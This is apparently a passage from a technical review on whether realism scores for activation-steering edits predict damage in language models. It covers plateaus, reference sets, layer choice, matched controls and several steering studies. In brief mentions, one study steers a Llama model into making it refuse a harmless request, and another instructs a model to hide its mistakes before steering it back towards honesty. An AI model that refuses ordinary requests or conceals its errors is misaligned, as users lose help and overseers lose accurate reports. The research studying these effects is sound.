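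Natural states usually grew slightly in length as they passed through a group of layers, while synthetic states often shrank. At the best layer for each model, a threshold on growth separated natural from Gaussian states with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. These layers were the best of many, so a typical layer would do worse.

Finlayson and colleagues also followed circular paths that passed through two natural states. The layers brought points near each state closer together, relative to points elsewhere on the path, and stretched the path between the two states. The researchers interpret the compressed parts as separate basins and the stretched part as a barrier. Pairs of synthetic states usually shared one basin without a barrier. On a fresh sample of 128 natural pairs, barrier height separated natural from synthetic pairs with AUROCs of 0.938 to 0.996.

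These AUROCs describe how well a measurement separates natural from synthetic states, but they don't show that the synthetic states damage the output. In Llama, the growth rate of synthetic states approached that of natural states as they passed through more layers, which the researchers interpret as error correction. If that is right, a realism score at the edited layer can exaggerate the final effect. But a similar growth rate doesn't prove that a state has returned to the right place, because the state may have settled in a basin that belongs to another text.

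Steering can use such a move. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for states from refusals and another for states from helpful answers. Moving the state into the refusal basin at just one token position made the model refuse a harmless request. As the edit gets stronger, the distance to the nearest natural state would probably rise towards the barrier and fall again on the other side, but the output changes from an answer to a refusal and stays changed. A nearest-neighbour score could then be low both for a weak edit that does nothing and for a strong one that reverses the model's behaviour.

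### What a plateau does to a correlation

Even a perfect relationship between distance and damage can give a modest correlation if the damage begins at a threshold. Suppose edits have evenly spread distance scores and only the 10% with the highest scores leave the plateau. Those edits all change the output by the same amount, and the rest don't change it. The Pearson correlation is 0.52, which gives an R-squared of 0.27. The Spearman correlation is also 0.52, because all the harmless edits have the same outcome. AUROC is 1, because every harmful edit has a higher score than every harmless one. If only 2% of the edits leave the plateau, both correlations fall to 0.24 and AUROC is still 1.

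The result gets worse if the distance to the edge of the plateau varies with direction. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and half the edits cause damage beyond a distance of 1 and the other half beyond 3. AUROC then falls to 0.875, because between 1 and 3 whether an edit is harmful depends entirely on its direction, and the score doesn't help predict it.

A researcher who expects a plateau should plot the outcome against the score and report both a correlation and the AUROC for a stated damage threshold. The tested edits need to fall on both sides of the plateau's edge. If they all stay on the plateau, variation in the outcome is mostly noise, and a low correlation would not show that the score fails for stronger edits.

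### Is a sensitivity measure a realism score?

Capacity predicts the KL of small edits directly from the weights of the later layers, but it doesn't measure realism. It requires no reference set, and it is 0 for any edit in the null space of G, however far the edit moves the state. It can also be high for an edit that turns one natural state into another.

Capacity is therefore a useful baseline for judging realism scores. A researcher could predict KL from capacity alone, then check whether adding Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance improves the prediction on new edits. An improvement is most likely for strong edits, which more often cross the edge of a plateau.

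Calculating capacity for a single edit saves almost no compute over running the edit itself. Wang and colleagues estimate Jv by running the later layers twice, once with a tiny step along v and once with a tiny step against it. Running those layers once with the actual edit gives the exact KL at that position. Shafran and Geva use automatic differentiation, which avoids the two runs but still requires a pass through the later layers.

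Capacity takes less computation per edit when a researcher compares many edits of the same state. Forming G exactly for a model with 8 billion parameters would take thousands of such calculations. Wang and colleagues approximate its 50 most important directions with 140 multiplications by G, which take 280 forward and 140 backward passes through the later layers. After that, scoring another edit takes only a small matrix multiplication. Every new context needs its own approximation, so the method saves computation only with several hundred candidate edits per context.

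Averaging G over many contexts is a compromise that takes less compute. Shafran and Geva averaged G for each concept and layer, then trained linear probes that could use only the 128 most sensitive directions of the average. Compared with ordinary probes, steering with these probes improved the median score for concept expression and fluency by between 17% on Llama and 118% on Gemma, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An averaged G can therefore retain useful information even though sensitivity varies between contexts, and scoring an edit with it takes no more compute than a Mahalanobis distance.

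## How reference data, layer and edit strength change the correlation

Two researchers can test the same realism score on the same kind of edit and find correlations of opposite sign, depending on which natural states they put in the reference set, which layer they score, and how much they vary the edit strength.

### All natural states or only the intended class

For an X-ray classifier, the reference set could contain hidden states from all X-rays, or only from those that show the concept the doctor has just added. Grant and colleagues use the narrower definition and call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the region of its target class. Vogels and colleagues similarly compare steered states only with states from prompts on which the model shows the wanted behaviour.

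A reference set containing only the target class can make the correlation negative for weak edits. Suppose the hidden states of two classes average −2 and +2 along one axis, and an edit moves a state from −2 towards +2. As the edit gets stronger, the distance to the target class average falls from 4 to 0 while the KL divergence rises, so the Spearman correlation across these edits is −1. For edits that move the state beyond +2, distance and KL divergence rise together, and the correlation is +1. If the reference set contains both classes equally, its average is 0, and the correlation changes sign at half the edit strength.

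The narrow reference set gives a poor score to a weak edit that has hardly changed anything, because the score partly measures whether the edit has reached its target. The broad set avoids this but can give a good score to a state that is typical of the wrong class. A validation study can report scores against both sets.

Grant and colleagues go further and pair each edited state with the natural state it is supposed to imitate. For a sparse autoencoder, the natural state is the one the autoencoder reconstructs. For a patched subspace, the natural state comes from an input that naturally has the values the patch should produce. Such inputs can be rare, and in one experiment the team had to generate new token sequences because the dataset contained few matches.

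### Token position and domain

Vogels and colleagues build their reference set from the last token of each prompt. They avoid answer tokens because hidden states there may follow a different distribution. However, their method also steers generated tokens and compares them with the same reference set. A generated token's score can therefore include a difference between prompts and answers that the edit did not cause.

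Researchers can avoid this by recording natural states at the positions they plan to edit. For generated text, they can also run the unedited model over the steered text, so that the natural and edited states have the same context. But if the steered text is a repetitive loop, the reference set will contain states from that loop, and the edit that caused it may look typical.

Topic can affect a score even more strongly. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that scores how similar a prompt's hidden state is to a reference set, and weakens steering when the similarity is low. The reference set was 817 prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. On a Llama model, the score separated these prompts from unedited prompts in four other datasets, with AUROCs from 0.84 for a set of factual questions to 1.00.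 The AUROC for school mathematics problems was 0.98.

This separation is useful for a method that should act on only one kind of question, but it would confound a validation study, because an ordinary mathematics problem would count as highly unusual before any edit. Pooling prompts from several domains then creates a spurious correlation if the model is also easier to disturb on unfamiliar topics, and can hide a real one if the model is harder to disturb on them.

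Unedited states have different realism scores even within one domain, although their KL divergence is always 0. It therefore makes sense to record the score before the edit too, and to test both the change in score and the final score.

### Sample size and natural baselines

A small reference set makes new natural states look unusual. Suppose natural states follow a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and a researcher estimates their average and covariance from 200 of them. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is 99.5 for those 200 states but 204 for new states from the same distribution, because the estimates fit the 200 states more closely than they fit new ones. If the researcher sets a limit at the 95th percentile of the 200 reference states, more than 99% of new natural states will exceed it, instead of 5%. With 10,000 reference states, about 6% will.

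A fixed limit on Mahalanobis distance flags more natural states as the number of dimensions grows. The default limit in *reward-lens* is 2. If natural states are normally distributed and their mean and covariance are known exactly, this limit flags 5% of them in one dimension and 95% in ten. Language model components usually have many more than ten dimensions, so the library could flag almost any state, edited or not.

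Researchers can avoid both problems by also scoring natural states that they kept out of the reference set. These states should come from the same layer, token positions and domain as the edited states. Researchers can then report an edited state's score as a percentile of the held-out natural scores. A percentile of 99 means that the edited state is less typical than 99% of the held-out states, regardless of the score's units or the number of dimensions.

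Percentiles stop being informative for strong edits, because every state beyond the most extreme natural one gets a percentile of 100. To rank those edits, researchers also need the raw score, which they can divide by the median score of the held-out natural states.

### What the top principal components leave out

The principal components that Vogels and colleagues keep explain only 40% of the variance. Natural states vary little along each discarded direction, so even a small departure along one would be unusual, but the score doesn't measure it. A random edit in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 1.2% of its squared length in any 50 of them.

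Research on detecting unusual inputs suggests that this loss can matter. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examined a classifier's last hidden states. The classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the top nine components and 20.5% accurate using only the other 503. Yet unusual and adversarial inputs varied more than ordinary ones even along components that contributed little to classification. *MaRS* (2026), a method for detecting unusual inputs, compares how far such inputs deviate with how much ordinary ones vary. This ratio was 1.64 times as large in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones.

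Low-variance directions do not always help. When *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) compared two similar collections of small photographs, only the 120 highest-variance directions separated them, and the rest obscured the difference. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that which directions help depends on the model. Some image models needed only a few directions for good detection, others needed most of them, and one did best with mainly low-variance directions.

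These studies measured how well unusual inputs can be detected rather than how much damage edits do. A departure that is easy to detect may still be harmless. Researchers can learn more by computing one score within the top components and another for the remainder, then checking whether each predicts the outcome.

### Which layer to score

Raw distances from different layers should not be pooled, because hidden states tend to get longer with depth. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), their length grew by a factor of 4.3 across the layers studied in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

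Pooling edits from different layers can turn a perfect positive correlation negative. Suppose two edits at an early layer have distances of 1 and 2 and KLs of 0.4 and 0.8. At a late layer, where hidden states are four times as long, two edits have distances of 4 and 8 and KLs of 0.1 and 0.2. The Spearman correlation is 1 within each layer but −0.6 across all four edits. Dividing each distance by the typical hidden-state length at its layer raises the pooled correlation to only 0.45, because edits of the same relative length have different effects at the two layers.

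Real models also show such differences. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four language models towards one behaviour and measured another, setting the length of each edit to 0.20 times the average length of unedited hidden states at the same layer. The other behaviour's probability changed by an average of about 3.6 percentage points when the edit was made 42% of the way through the model, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points at the six other depths tested. Correlations should therefore be calculated within each layer before they are averaged.

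A researcher can also edit one layer and compute the score at a later one. The later score includes the effect of the layers in between, so it reflects plateaus, which the score at the edited layer misses. But computing it requires running those layers, and close to the output it almost measures the outcome. A high correlation there would not show that the score can predict damage with little compute.

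The choice of layer also affects how well a score separates natural from unnatural states. Finlayson and colleagues used growth in length to tell natural from Gaussian states in Llama, with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 18, but 0.85 at layer 1, 0.79 at layer 11 and 0.56 at layer 31. Testing only one layer could therefore make the measurement look almost perfect or barely better than chance.

Trying every layer and reporting the best result exaggerates the correlation. With 20 edits and no real relationship, the highest of 32 independent correlations would average about 0.46. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the exaggeration is smaller in practice, but the chosen layer still needs a test on new edits.

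Choosing a layer by its realism score has problems. For one of their plots, Grant and colleagues chose layer 10 of a Llama model because the Earth Mover's Distance between natural and edited states was lowest there. But the layer with the lowest distance did not always look the least divergent when plotted, possibly because the plots show only two principal components while the distance uses all 4,096 dimensions. The distance also depends on the length of the hidden states, which may favour earlier layers.

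### When the score only rediscovers strength

If stronger steering moves hidden states further off-manifold, as *Why Steering Works* assumes, a correlation between distance and damage may come entirely from strength. Suppose a researcher tests two edits at each of three strengths:

| Edit | Strength | Distance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
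| E | 3 | 5 | 1.0 |
| F | 3 | 6 | 0.9 |

The Spearman correlation between distance and KL is 0.83 across all six edits, but −1 within each strength. At each strength, the edit with the greater distance has the lower KL, so someone who used the score to choose between two edits of equal strength would always pick the more disruptive one.

The score only reflects edit strength. Strength itself has a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with KL, so a researcher would predict KL better by reading the strength from the settings than by scoring the hidden states.

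Strength alone also predicts damage well in real experiments. Raj measured how much 56 steering settings worsened four models' predictions on ordinary text. The Spearman correlation between relative strength and the rise in loss was 0.82 overall, and between 0.56 and 0.91 within individual models. All 56 settings came from a procedure that limited performance drops on three benchmarks, so the relationship was strong even among fairly mild edits. A realism score with a correlation of 0.8 on these edits might have added nothing to what strength already predicted.

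Too little variation in realism scores can hide their relationship to downstream damage. The method by Vogels and colleagues places an edited state exactly on its distance limit whenever it can bring the state within that limit. These edits all have the same score at the edited layer, so no correlation can be calculated, even if the score would predict damage across a wider range.

### Matched controls in SteerCheck

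Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, used matched controls to ask whether a steering vector's effect is specific to its concept. Their vector was meant to stop a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from agreeing with users who are wrong. They compared it with 960 other directions at the same layer, from three families of 320:

- Random directions from the whole space.
- Random directions within the top eight principal components.
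- Sign-randomised directions. The steering vector is an average of differences between paired examples, and for each control the researchers reversed a random selection of these differences before averaging.

Instead of matching the directions by length, they adjusted the strength of each one until it caused the same off-target KL, between 0.09 and 0.11, on neutral prompts over 16 tokens. They never used the target behaviour to set the strength. For small edits, the resulting change in a behaviour score s is approximately:

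change in s ≈ √(2 × off-target KL) × (vᵀ∇s) / √(vᵀGv)

Here ∇s is the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest, and G is the matrix from the small-edit law, averaged over the neutral prompts. When the KL is fixed, directions differ in effect because of how well they align with the behaviour, not how much they disturb the output in general.

The steering vector changed the difference between the logits of the two answers by 4.23. Random directions from the whole space, chosen without any information about the concept, changed it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much. None of the 320 random directions matched the steering vector's effect, nor did any direction from the top components. But four sign-randomised directions exceeded it, which was enough to fail the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

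Those four were not unrelated to the concept. Their cosine similarity with the steering vector was between 0.80 and 0.93, and a quarter of all sign-randomised directions had a similarity of at least 0.5. Reversing pairs at random does not reliably remove the concept if the differences mostly lie along one line. The researchers estimate the typical size of the remaining similarity with a ratio:

A = typical size of each difference along the steering vector ÷ typical length of each difference

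Both typical sizes are root mean squares. A was 0.61 here, close to the measured standard deviation of cosine similarity, 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't necessarily reduce it. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so researchers who use this control should report how similar the control directions are to the original. The comparison of effects covers only one behaviour in one model at one layer.

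### Matched controls in the frontier study

Raj tested more settings, with fewer controls for each. For seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, he looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the estimated loss on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, he applied the limit to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. This produced 109 different settings, which he fixed before running any controls.

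For each setting, he drew 20 random directions of the same length, 20 sign-randomised directions of the same length, and 20 random directions adjusted to the same off-target KL. He measured that KL on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, accepted differences of up to 10%, and found a match in 94.7% of attempts.

The steering vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the average for each type of control was below 0.4 points. A steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 105 of 109 settings when the controls were matched for length, 92 when they were matched for KL and 79 when they were sign-randomised directions. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because 20 directions are too few to locate that percentile precisely.

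Raj's near-zero averages seem to conflict with SteerCheck, where random directions produced a quarter of the effect. This may be partly because Raj averaged over settings that promote a behaviour and settings that suppress it. If random edits push the answers the same way in both, the shifts count as a gain in one and a loss in the other, and largely cancel.

Neither study computed a realism score, but their controls show what each kind of matching can rule out:

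| Matched quantity | Explanation ruled out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Edit length | The longer edit has the larger effect | How sensitive the later layers are to the direction |
| Examples and construction | Any vector built this way from these examples has the effect | Similarity to the original vector |
| Off-target KL | General disruption of the output causes the effect | Edit length and realism score |
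| Intended effect | One edit scores worse only because it works better | Edit length |

Matching edits by off-target KL gives them all the same off-target KL, so a realism score can no longer predict it. A researcher who wants to predict KL should match edits by length instead. Matching by KL is useful for testing whether the score predicts another kind of damage, such as lost accuracy, among edits that disturb neutral prompts equally.

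### The test a realism score should pass

The correlation should hold among edits of the same strength. To check this, a researcher can rank the edits separately for each combination of layer and relative strength, calculate the correlation within each combination, and average the results. This would reveal the problem with the score in the six-edit example.

The correlation should also hold among edits with the same intended effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of how well two sets of hidden states separate correlate with how well steering works, even after controlling for major confounders. If a realism score correlates with steering success in the same way, it may predict the size of the intended change and not the damage. Edits should be matched on their intended effect for each input, because equal averages can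 hide large differences. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), fixed-strength methods produced widely spread concept scores even when the researchers had adjusted them to the same average.

Edits with the same intended effect can differ in length, since a poorly chosen vector needs more strength to reach the target. The realism score therefore has to improve on predictions from L2 length. One way to test this is to predict the outcome from layer and length alone, then add the score and check whether prediction error on new edits falls.

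The new edits should involve concepts and editing methods that were not used to choose the score. A random split is not enough, because it can put the same steering vector in both the training and test data at different strengths. Raj's results also suggest that low damage carries over to new data less reliably than the intended effect. Of 24 settings chosen under the 1-point limit, 23 still changed the behaviour on new examples, but only nine stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. He cautions that wide confidence intervals may explain some of these failures.

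Confidence intervals need to account for edits that share a concept. Suppose a study has 20 concepts with 250 edits each, and outcomes for the same concept have a correlation of 0.2. For estimating an average, these 5,000 edits give only as much information as about 98 independent ones. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole concepts instead of single edits. Raj faced a similar problem when he tested whether the similarity between two steering vectors predicts how steering one behaviour changes another. He had 1,176 measurements but only seven behaviours, so he shuffled the behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways. The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/5,040, or about 0.0002, however many measurements there are.

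Finally, a study should define damage and set a score threshold in advance, then report both error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate edits are damaging, and the threshold flags 90% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. Only 45 of the 235 flagged edits are damaging, so discarding them all would lose 190 harmless ones. If researchers instead run full tests on only the flagged edits, they avoid about three quarters of the testing but miss five damaging edits.

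## Reported correlations between scores and outcomes

One clear link between distance and outcome comes from a small synthetic network. In other work, researchers predicted side effects from the steering direction alone or plotted how outputs change as steering gets stronger. None of these experiments compared the scores of individual edited states with the damage each edit did.

### Divergence and accuracy in a synthetic network

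Grant and colleagues asked whether edits that diverge less from natural states carry over better to new data. They generated vectors with 18 coordinates instead of taking hidden states from a real model. Two coordinates carried features, one with two possible values and the other with five, and each of the ten combinations defined a class. The other 16 coordinates were noise. They then trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the class.

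The edits came from distributed alignment search, a method that learns a linear transformation of the hidden state so that one coordinate encodes a chosen feature. An edit replaces that coordinate with its value from another state and then reverses the transformation. The edit succeeds if the classifier predicts the class defined by the new combination of features.

For the test on new data, the team formed two groups of four classes, one closely spaced and one widely spaced. They trained transformations on one group and measured how often the edits succeeded in the other. Some transformations learned to produce the right class, some learned to place edited states close to natural states with the same features, and some learned both. With two groups, five random seeds and three training methods, there were 30 transformations. A regression across them gave:

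share of successful edits = 0.989 − 0.342 × Earth Mover's Distance

The distance is between edited and natural states from the training group, measured along the feature directions only. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is −0.423 to −0.262. R-squared is 0.73 (F(1,28) = 75.28), which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of −0.85. The appendix describes separate regressions for this task and for one whose training and test classes overlap, but it contains only one table.

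A few transformations probably account for much of this correlation. The table implies a mean distance of about 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. A distance can't be negative, so most of that spread must come from a few large values. The regression errors also have a long tail towards low accuracy, with a skewness of −2.2 and a kurtosis of 10.7, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. The confidence interval assumes roughly normal errors, so it may be unreliable with only 30 data points.

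The training method could also explain the correlation. Two of the three methods train edited states to lie close to natural ones, and if that training improves accuracy for some other reason, distance and accuracy will still correlate across the 30 transformations. Calculating the correlation within each method would show whether distance predicts accuracy independently of the method.

Even if the relationship is real, it has limited use for judging an edit. Each distance describes all the edits from one transformation, so it can't identify which of them will fail. The same figures imply that about 97% of edits succeeded on average, and that rate was only 3 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in distance. Success also meant only that an edit produced the intended class. The experiment did not measure whether successful edits disturbed anything else.

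### Predicting side effects from a steering direction

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, made many more edits. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains one direction for each feature, and adding that direction to a model's hidden state steers the model. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each edit added one feature's direction, at strength 1, at the last token of a 48-token Wikipedia passage. For every feature, the passages included some where it was highly active, some chosen at random and some where it was weak or silent.

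The two main outcomes were stability and the collateral count. Stability measures how similar an edit's effects are in different passages. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit changes in each passage and the mean logit change across passages. The collateral count is the number of features at a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

Stability and the collateral count measure damage only indirectly. An edit that harms the output in the same way every time has perfect stability. The collateral count includes changes that the edit was meant to produce, and it is measured at a hidden layer, so some of the changes it counts may never reach the output.

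Duan calculated the predictors before making any edit and divided them into groups:

- Firing frequency is how often the feature is active.
- Activation size covers statistics such as its average and maximum activation.
- Geometry covers the lengths of the feature's dictionary direction and of the vector that detects the feature, the angle between them, and crowding, which is how closely the dictionary direction resembles its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
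- Co-activation describes which other features are active at the same time.
- Direct logit effect is what the final matrix would do to the direction if no layers came in between.

Duan used regression to combine the predictors in each group and tested it on features left out of the fitting. The table gives the Spearman correlations between predicted and measured outcomes. The last column combines all the groups except activation size.

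| Model | Outcome | Firing frequency | Activation size | Geometry | Co-activation | Direct logit effect | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Stability | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small | Collateral count | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Stability | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-70M | Collateral count | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
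| Gemma-2-2B | Stability | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Collateral count | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stability | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.37 | – | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collateral count | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.54 | – | 0.51 | 0.63 |

These correlations come without confidence intervals. If the 300 features are independent, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.63, so most of the combined predictions are clearly better than chance.

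The best predictor changes from model to model. Geometry predicts the collateral count well in GPT-2 and hardly at all in Pythia, where the direct logit effect does best. This may be because only one layer follows the edit in Pythia, so the direct logit effect leaves out little of the later processing. Duan concludes that the procedure transfers between models but that no single predictor does.

The results also depend on how stability is defined. The table uses a version that penalises effects in opposite directions. With a version that ignores the sign of each cosine similarity, the combined prediction for Gemma falls from 0.40 to 0.03.

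### What remains after controlling for size

All the dictionary directions in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma have the same length, so with an edit strength of 1, every edit moved the hidden state equally far. Edit length therefore can't explain the correlations in these models. Many steering experiments don't rule out edit length, which is one requirement for a valid test.

L2 length varies across directions in Llama, so we can test how well it predicts outcomes there. Length correlated with the size of the logit change (Spearman 0.73) and with the collateral count (0.41). Approximate 95% intervals, assuming 300 independent features, are 0.67 to 0.78 and 0.31 to 0.51. Length also correlated with stability (0.37), so longer edits tended to look worse on one measure of side effects, collateral count, and better on the other, stability. When Duan repeated the experiment with a dictionary four times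 as large, the correlations with logit change and collateral count were 0.64 and 0.35.

These logit changes include the average change, which doesn't affect the model's probabilities, so the correlation with KL divergence could be different.

Two edits of the same length can change the logits by very different amounts. Duan therefore used a linear fit to remove the part of stability explained by the size of the logit change, the edit strength and the feature's natural activation, then predicted what was left.

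| Model | Combined, before | Combined, after | Geometry, before | Geometry, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The combined predictions still work well except in Gemma. Geometry alone loses most of its predictive value in Gemma and Llama, which suggests that in those models it mainly predicted the size of the effect.

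This control applies only to stability. For collateral changes, Duan instead divided the count by the size of the logit change. In Llama, this reduced the correlation from 0.54 to 0.27 for the geometry score and from 0.63 to 0.47 for the combined score.

A rank correlation can also be high when some predictions are very inaccurate. After the control for size, the combined predictors had an R-squared of 0.41 in GPT-2 but −0.17 in Gemma, where predicting the average for every feature would have been more accurate. Adding the activation-size statistics in GPT-2 raised the Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.56 to 0.59, but reduced R-squared to −93. The regression still ranked most features well, so the extra error probably comes from a few very inaccurate predictions. It could still be used to rank features, but it would be useless for estimating the size of a side effect.

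### Choosing unseen features

Duan also tested whether the predictions help to select features. A regression trained on some features ranked others by how clean their effects should be. Duan then steered on new passages with the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked features, in groups of 25 to 32. The groups came from features with similar predicted effect sizes.

In GPT-2, the group with the best predictions had higher stability than the worst group (0.61 compared with 0.54) and 13% fewer collateral changes per unit of logit change. The difference in collateral changes was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests, or when Duan doubled the edit strength. In Pythia, choosing the group with the best predictions improved stability but not collateral changes. In Llama, it reduced collateral changes per unit by 26% but did not significantly improve stability. In Gemma,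 the only gain was a 4% reduction in collateral changes per unit, and the two groups also differed slightly in effect size. With the larger Llama dictionary, the combined predictors showed no significant difference in either stability or collateral changes.

The results for KL divergence were weaker. KL did not differ significantly between the best and worst groups in Gemma, or in Pythia with the combined predictors. In GPT-2 the difference was significant, but the table gives both averages as 0.000, so it doesn't show how large the difference was or which group had the higher KL.

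The averages were about 0.007 in Pythia and 0.001 in Gemma. For comparison, SteerCheck, which tested whether a steering vector's effect was specific to its concept, used edits with an off-target KL of about 0.1. Duan's edits were very mild, so the predictions may not hold for edits strong enough to push a state off an activation plateau.

Duan's predictors are not realism scores, because they describe a feature rather than an edited state. Each feature gets one prediction, whatever the passage and wherever the edited state ends up. A crowded direction may even be a more natural one, since it resembles many dictionary directions, which natural states tend to use. Yet in GPT-2, features with more crowded directions had more collateral changes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.47. More movement along familiar directions might therefore disturb more of the model's features, although Duan did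 not measure how natural the edited states were.

### Displacement and text quality in a large model

Dose-response experiments vary the edit strength and record the effect on both the hidden state and the output. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, ran such experiments on Llama-3.3-70B. They instructed the model, in a system prompt, to hide its mistakes or be dismissive towards distressed users, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They tested honesty on 112 scenarios and compassion on 40 prompts.

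The study compared three methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token's state. The other two edit only states that fall on the wrong side of a boundary between honest and dishonest states, or between compassionate and dismissive ones. One moves these states to a fixed target value along the steering direction, and the other reflects them across the boundary.

For each strength, the team recorded the L2 length of the change in the hidden state and the average cross-entropy per token of the generated text. They calculated the cross-entropy by running the text through the unsteered model with a system prompt containing instructions to behave well. Both measures covered only the first 50 tokens.

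The relationship between displacement and cross-entropy depended on the method. With uniform steering towards honesty, both increased at higher strengths. With uniform steering towards compassion, displacement kept increasing, but cross-entropy was lowest near the setting that worked best. The two selective methods also had their lowest cross-entropy near their best settings, while their displacement hardly changed with strength. The results appear as plots with 95% intervals, without a correlation coefficient.

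Cross-entropy can fall at first as steering strength increases, because it also reflects the intended effect. A dishonest answer is unlikely under a prompt that asks for honesty, so steering the model towards honesty should make its text more probable. Once the model is honest enough, further steering may only make the text less natural. A single correlation across all strengths would mix these two effects, and could be close to zero even if displacement reliably caused damage at high strengths.

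Checking only the first 50 tokens may also miss later problems. At high strengths, uniform steering towards compassion increased the average response length from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. In long conversations, it also led to more repetition than the selective methods.

### A score of 36 standard deviations

Herbster and colleagues also recorded something close to a realism score. They projected each response's states onto the steering direction and measured how many standard deviations the result fell from the average of 50 well-behaved (honest or compassionate) responses. This is a signed, one-dimensional Mahalanobis distance.

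The method with a fixed target can move a state far along this scale without destroying the text. For honesty, the best setting placed edited tokens 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. A language model judge rated the resulting text 87 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the model with an honest system prompt and no steering. The honesty rating rose from 24 to 77. For compassion, the best setting was 24 standard deviations, and the coherence rating was 91, compared with 94.

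The standard deviations come from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens, so the edits would look less extreme on a per-token scale. Still, a limit at the 95th percentile of the reference responses would have ruled out both settings.

Comparing the methods at their best settings gives mixed evidence. In the honesty experiments, uniform steering had about three times the displacement of the selective methods on this scale, but coherence ratings were almost the same (89 for uniform steering, 87 and 89 for the others). In the compassion experiments, the difference in displacement was much greater, and uniform steering had the lowest coherence, at 87 compared with 91 and 95. It also lowered performance on all three general-ability benchmarks.

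The number of edited tokens may explain part of that loss, because uniform steering changes every token. The fixed-target method also lost general ability when it steered Llama towards honesty. The team traced this to ordinary benchmark prompts, whose states lay close to the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the method edited many tokens unrelated to honesty. A realism score for a single state does not measure how many states an edit changes.

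### The validity curve infers distance from strength

*Why Steering Works* gives the most explicit formula for damage as a function of distance from natural states. It combines the assumption that outputs lose validity off-manifold with steering results from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B. The outcome, called utility, is high when the model gives a high total probability to two prepared answers to each question, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. Utility usually peaked close to zero edit strength, then declined in both directions and levelled off.

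For positive edit strengths m, the paper models validity as:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

A second curve with its own constants covers negative strengths. The paper describes m₊ as the distance along the steering line to a point on the manifold, and L as a measure of how slowly the line leaves the manifold. It models utility as a constant plus a multiple of D(m).

Across two models, three datasets and seven combinations of editing and training method, the fits had an R-squared of 0.96 to 0.99 for utility and 0.83 to 0.99 for preference. Preference measures how strongly the model favours the answer with the concept.

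However, the main analysis estimates m₊ and L from the output curve and treats them as distances, without directly measuring how far any hidden state is from natural states. The model for utility has eight adjustable constants, which is a lot for a smooth curve with one peak. A good fit shows that the formula can describe how utility changes with edit strength, but other smooth curves of similar shape might fit just as well.

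The constants may not behave like distances. Suppose m₊ = 1, L = 4 and p = 1. Validity is then 0.8 for the unedited state, rises to 1 at a strength of 1, and falls to 0.2 at a strength of 5. The state edited at strength 1 therefore counts as more valid than the unedited state, although the paper assumes that validity decreases as the edit gets stronger in either direction. The formula is consistent with that assumption only if m₊ is 0.

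Utility also doesn't distinguish damage from other changes. It falls if steering leads the model to write a different but equally good answer, because both prepared answers become less likely.

If the formula's L describes how slowly a steering direction leaves the manifold, directions with a larger fitted L should have nearest-neighbour distances that grow more slowly with edit strength. Researchers could test this geometric interpretation by measuring those distances for several steering directions and comparing them with the fitted values of L.

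### Predicting success is a different question

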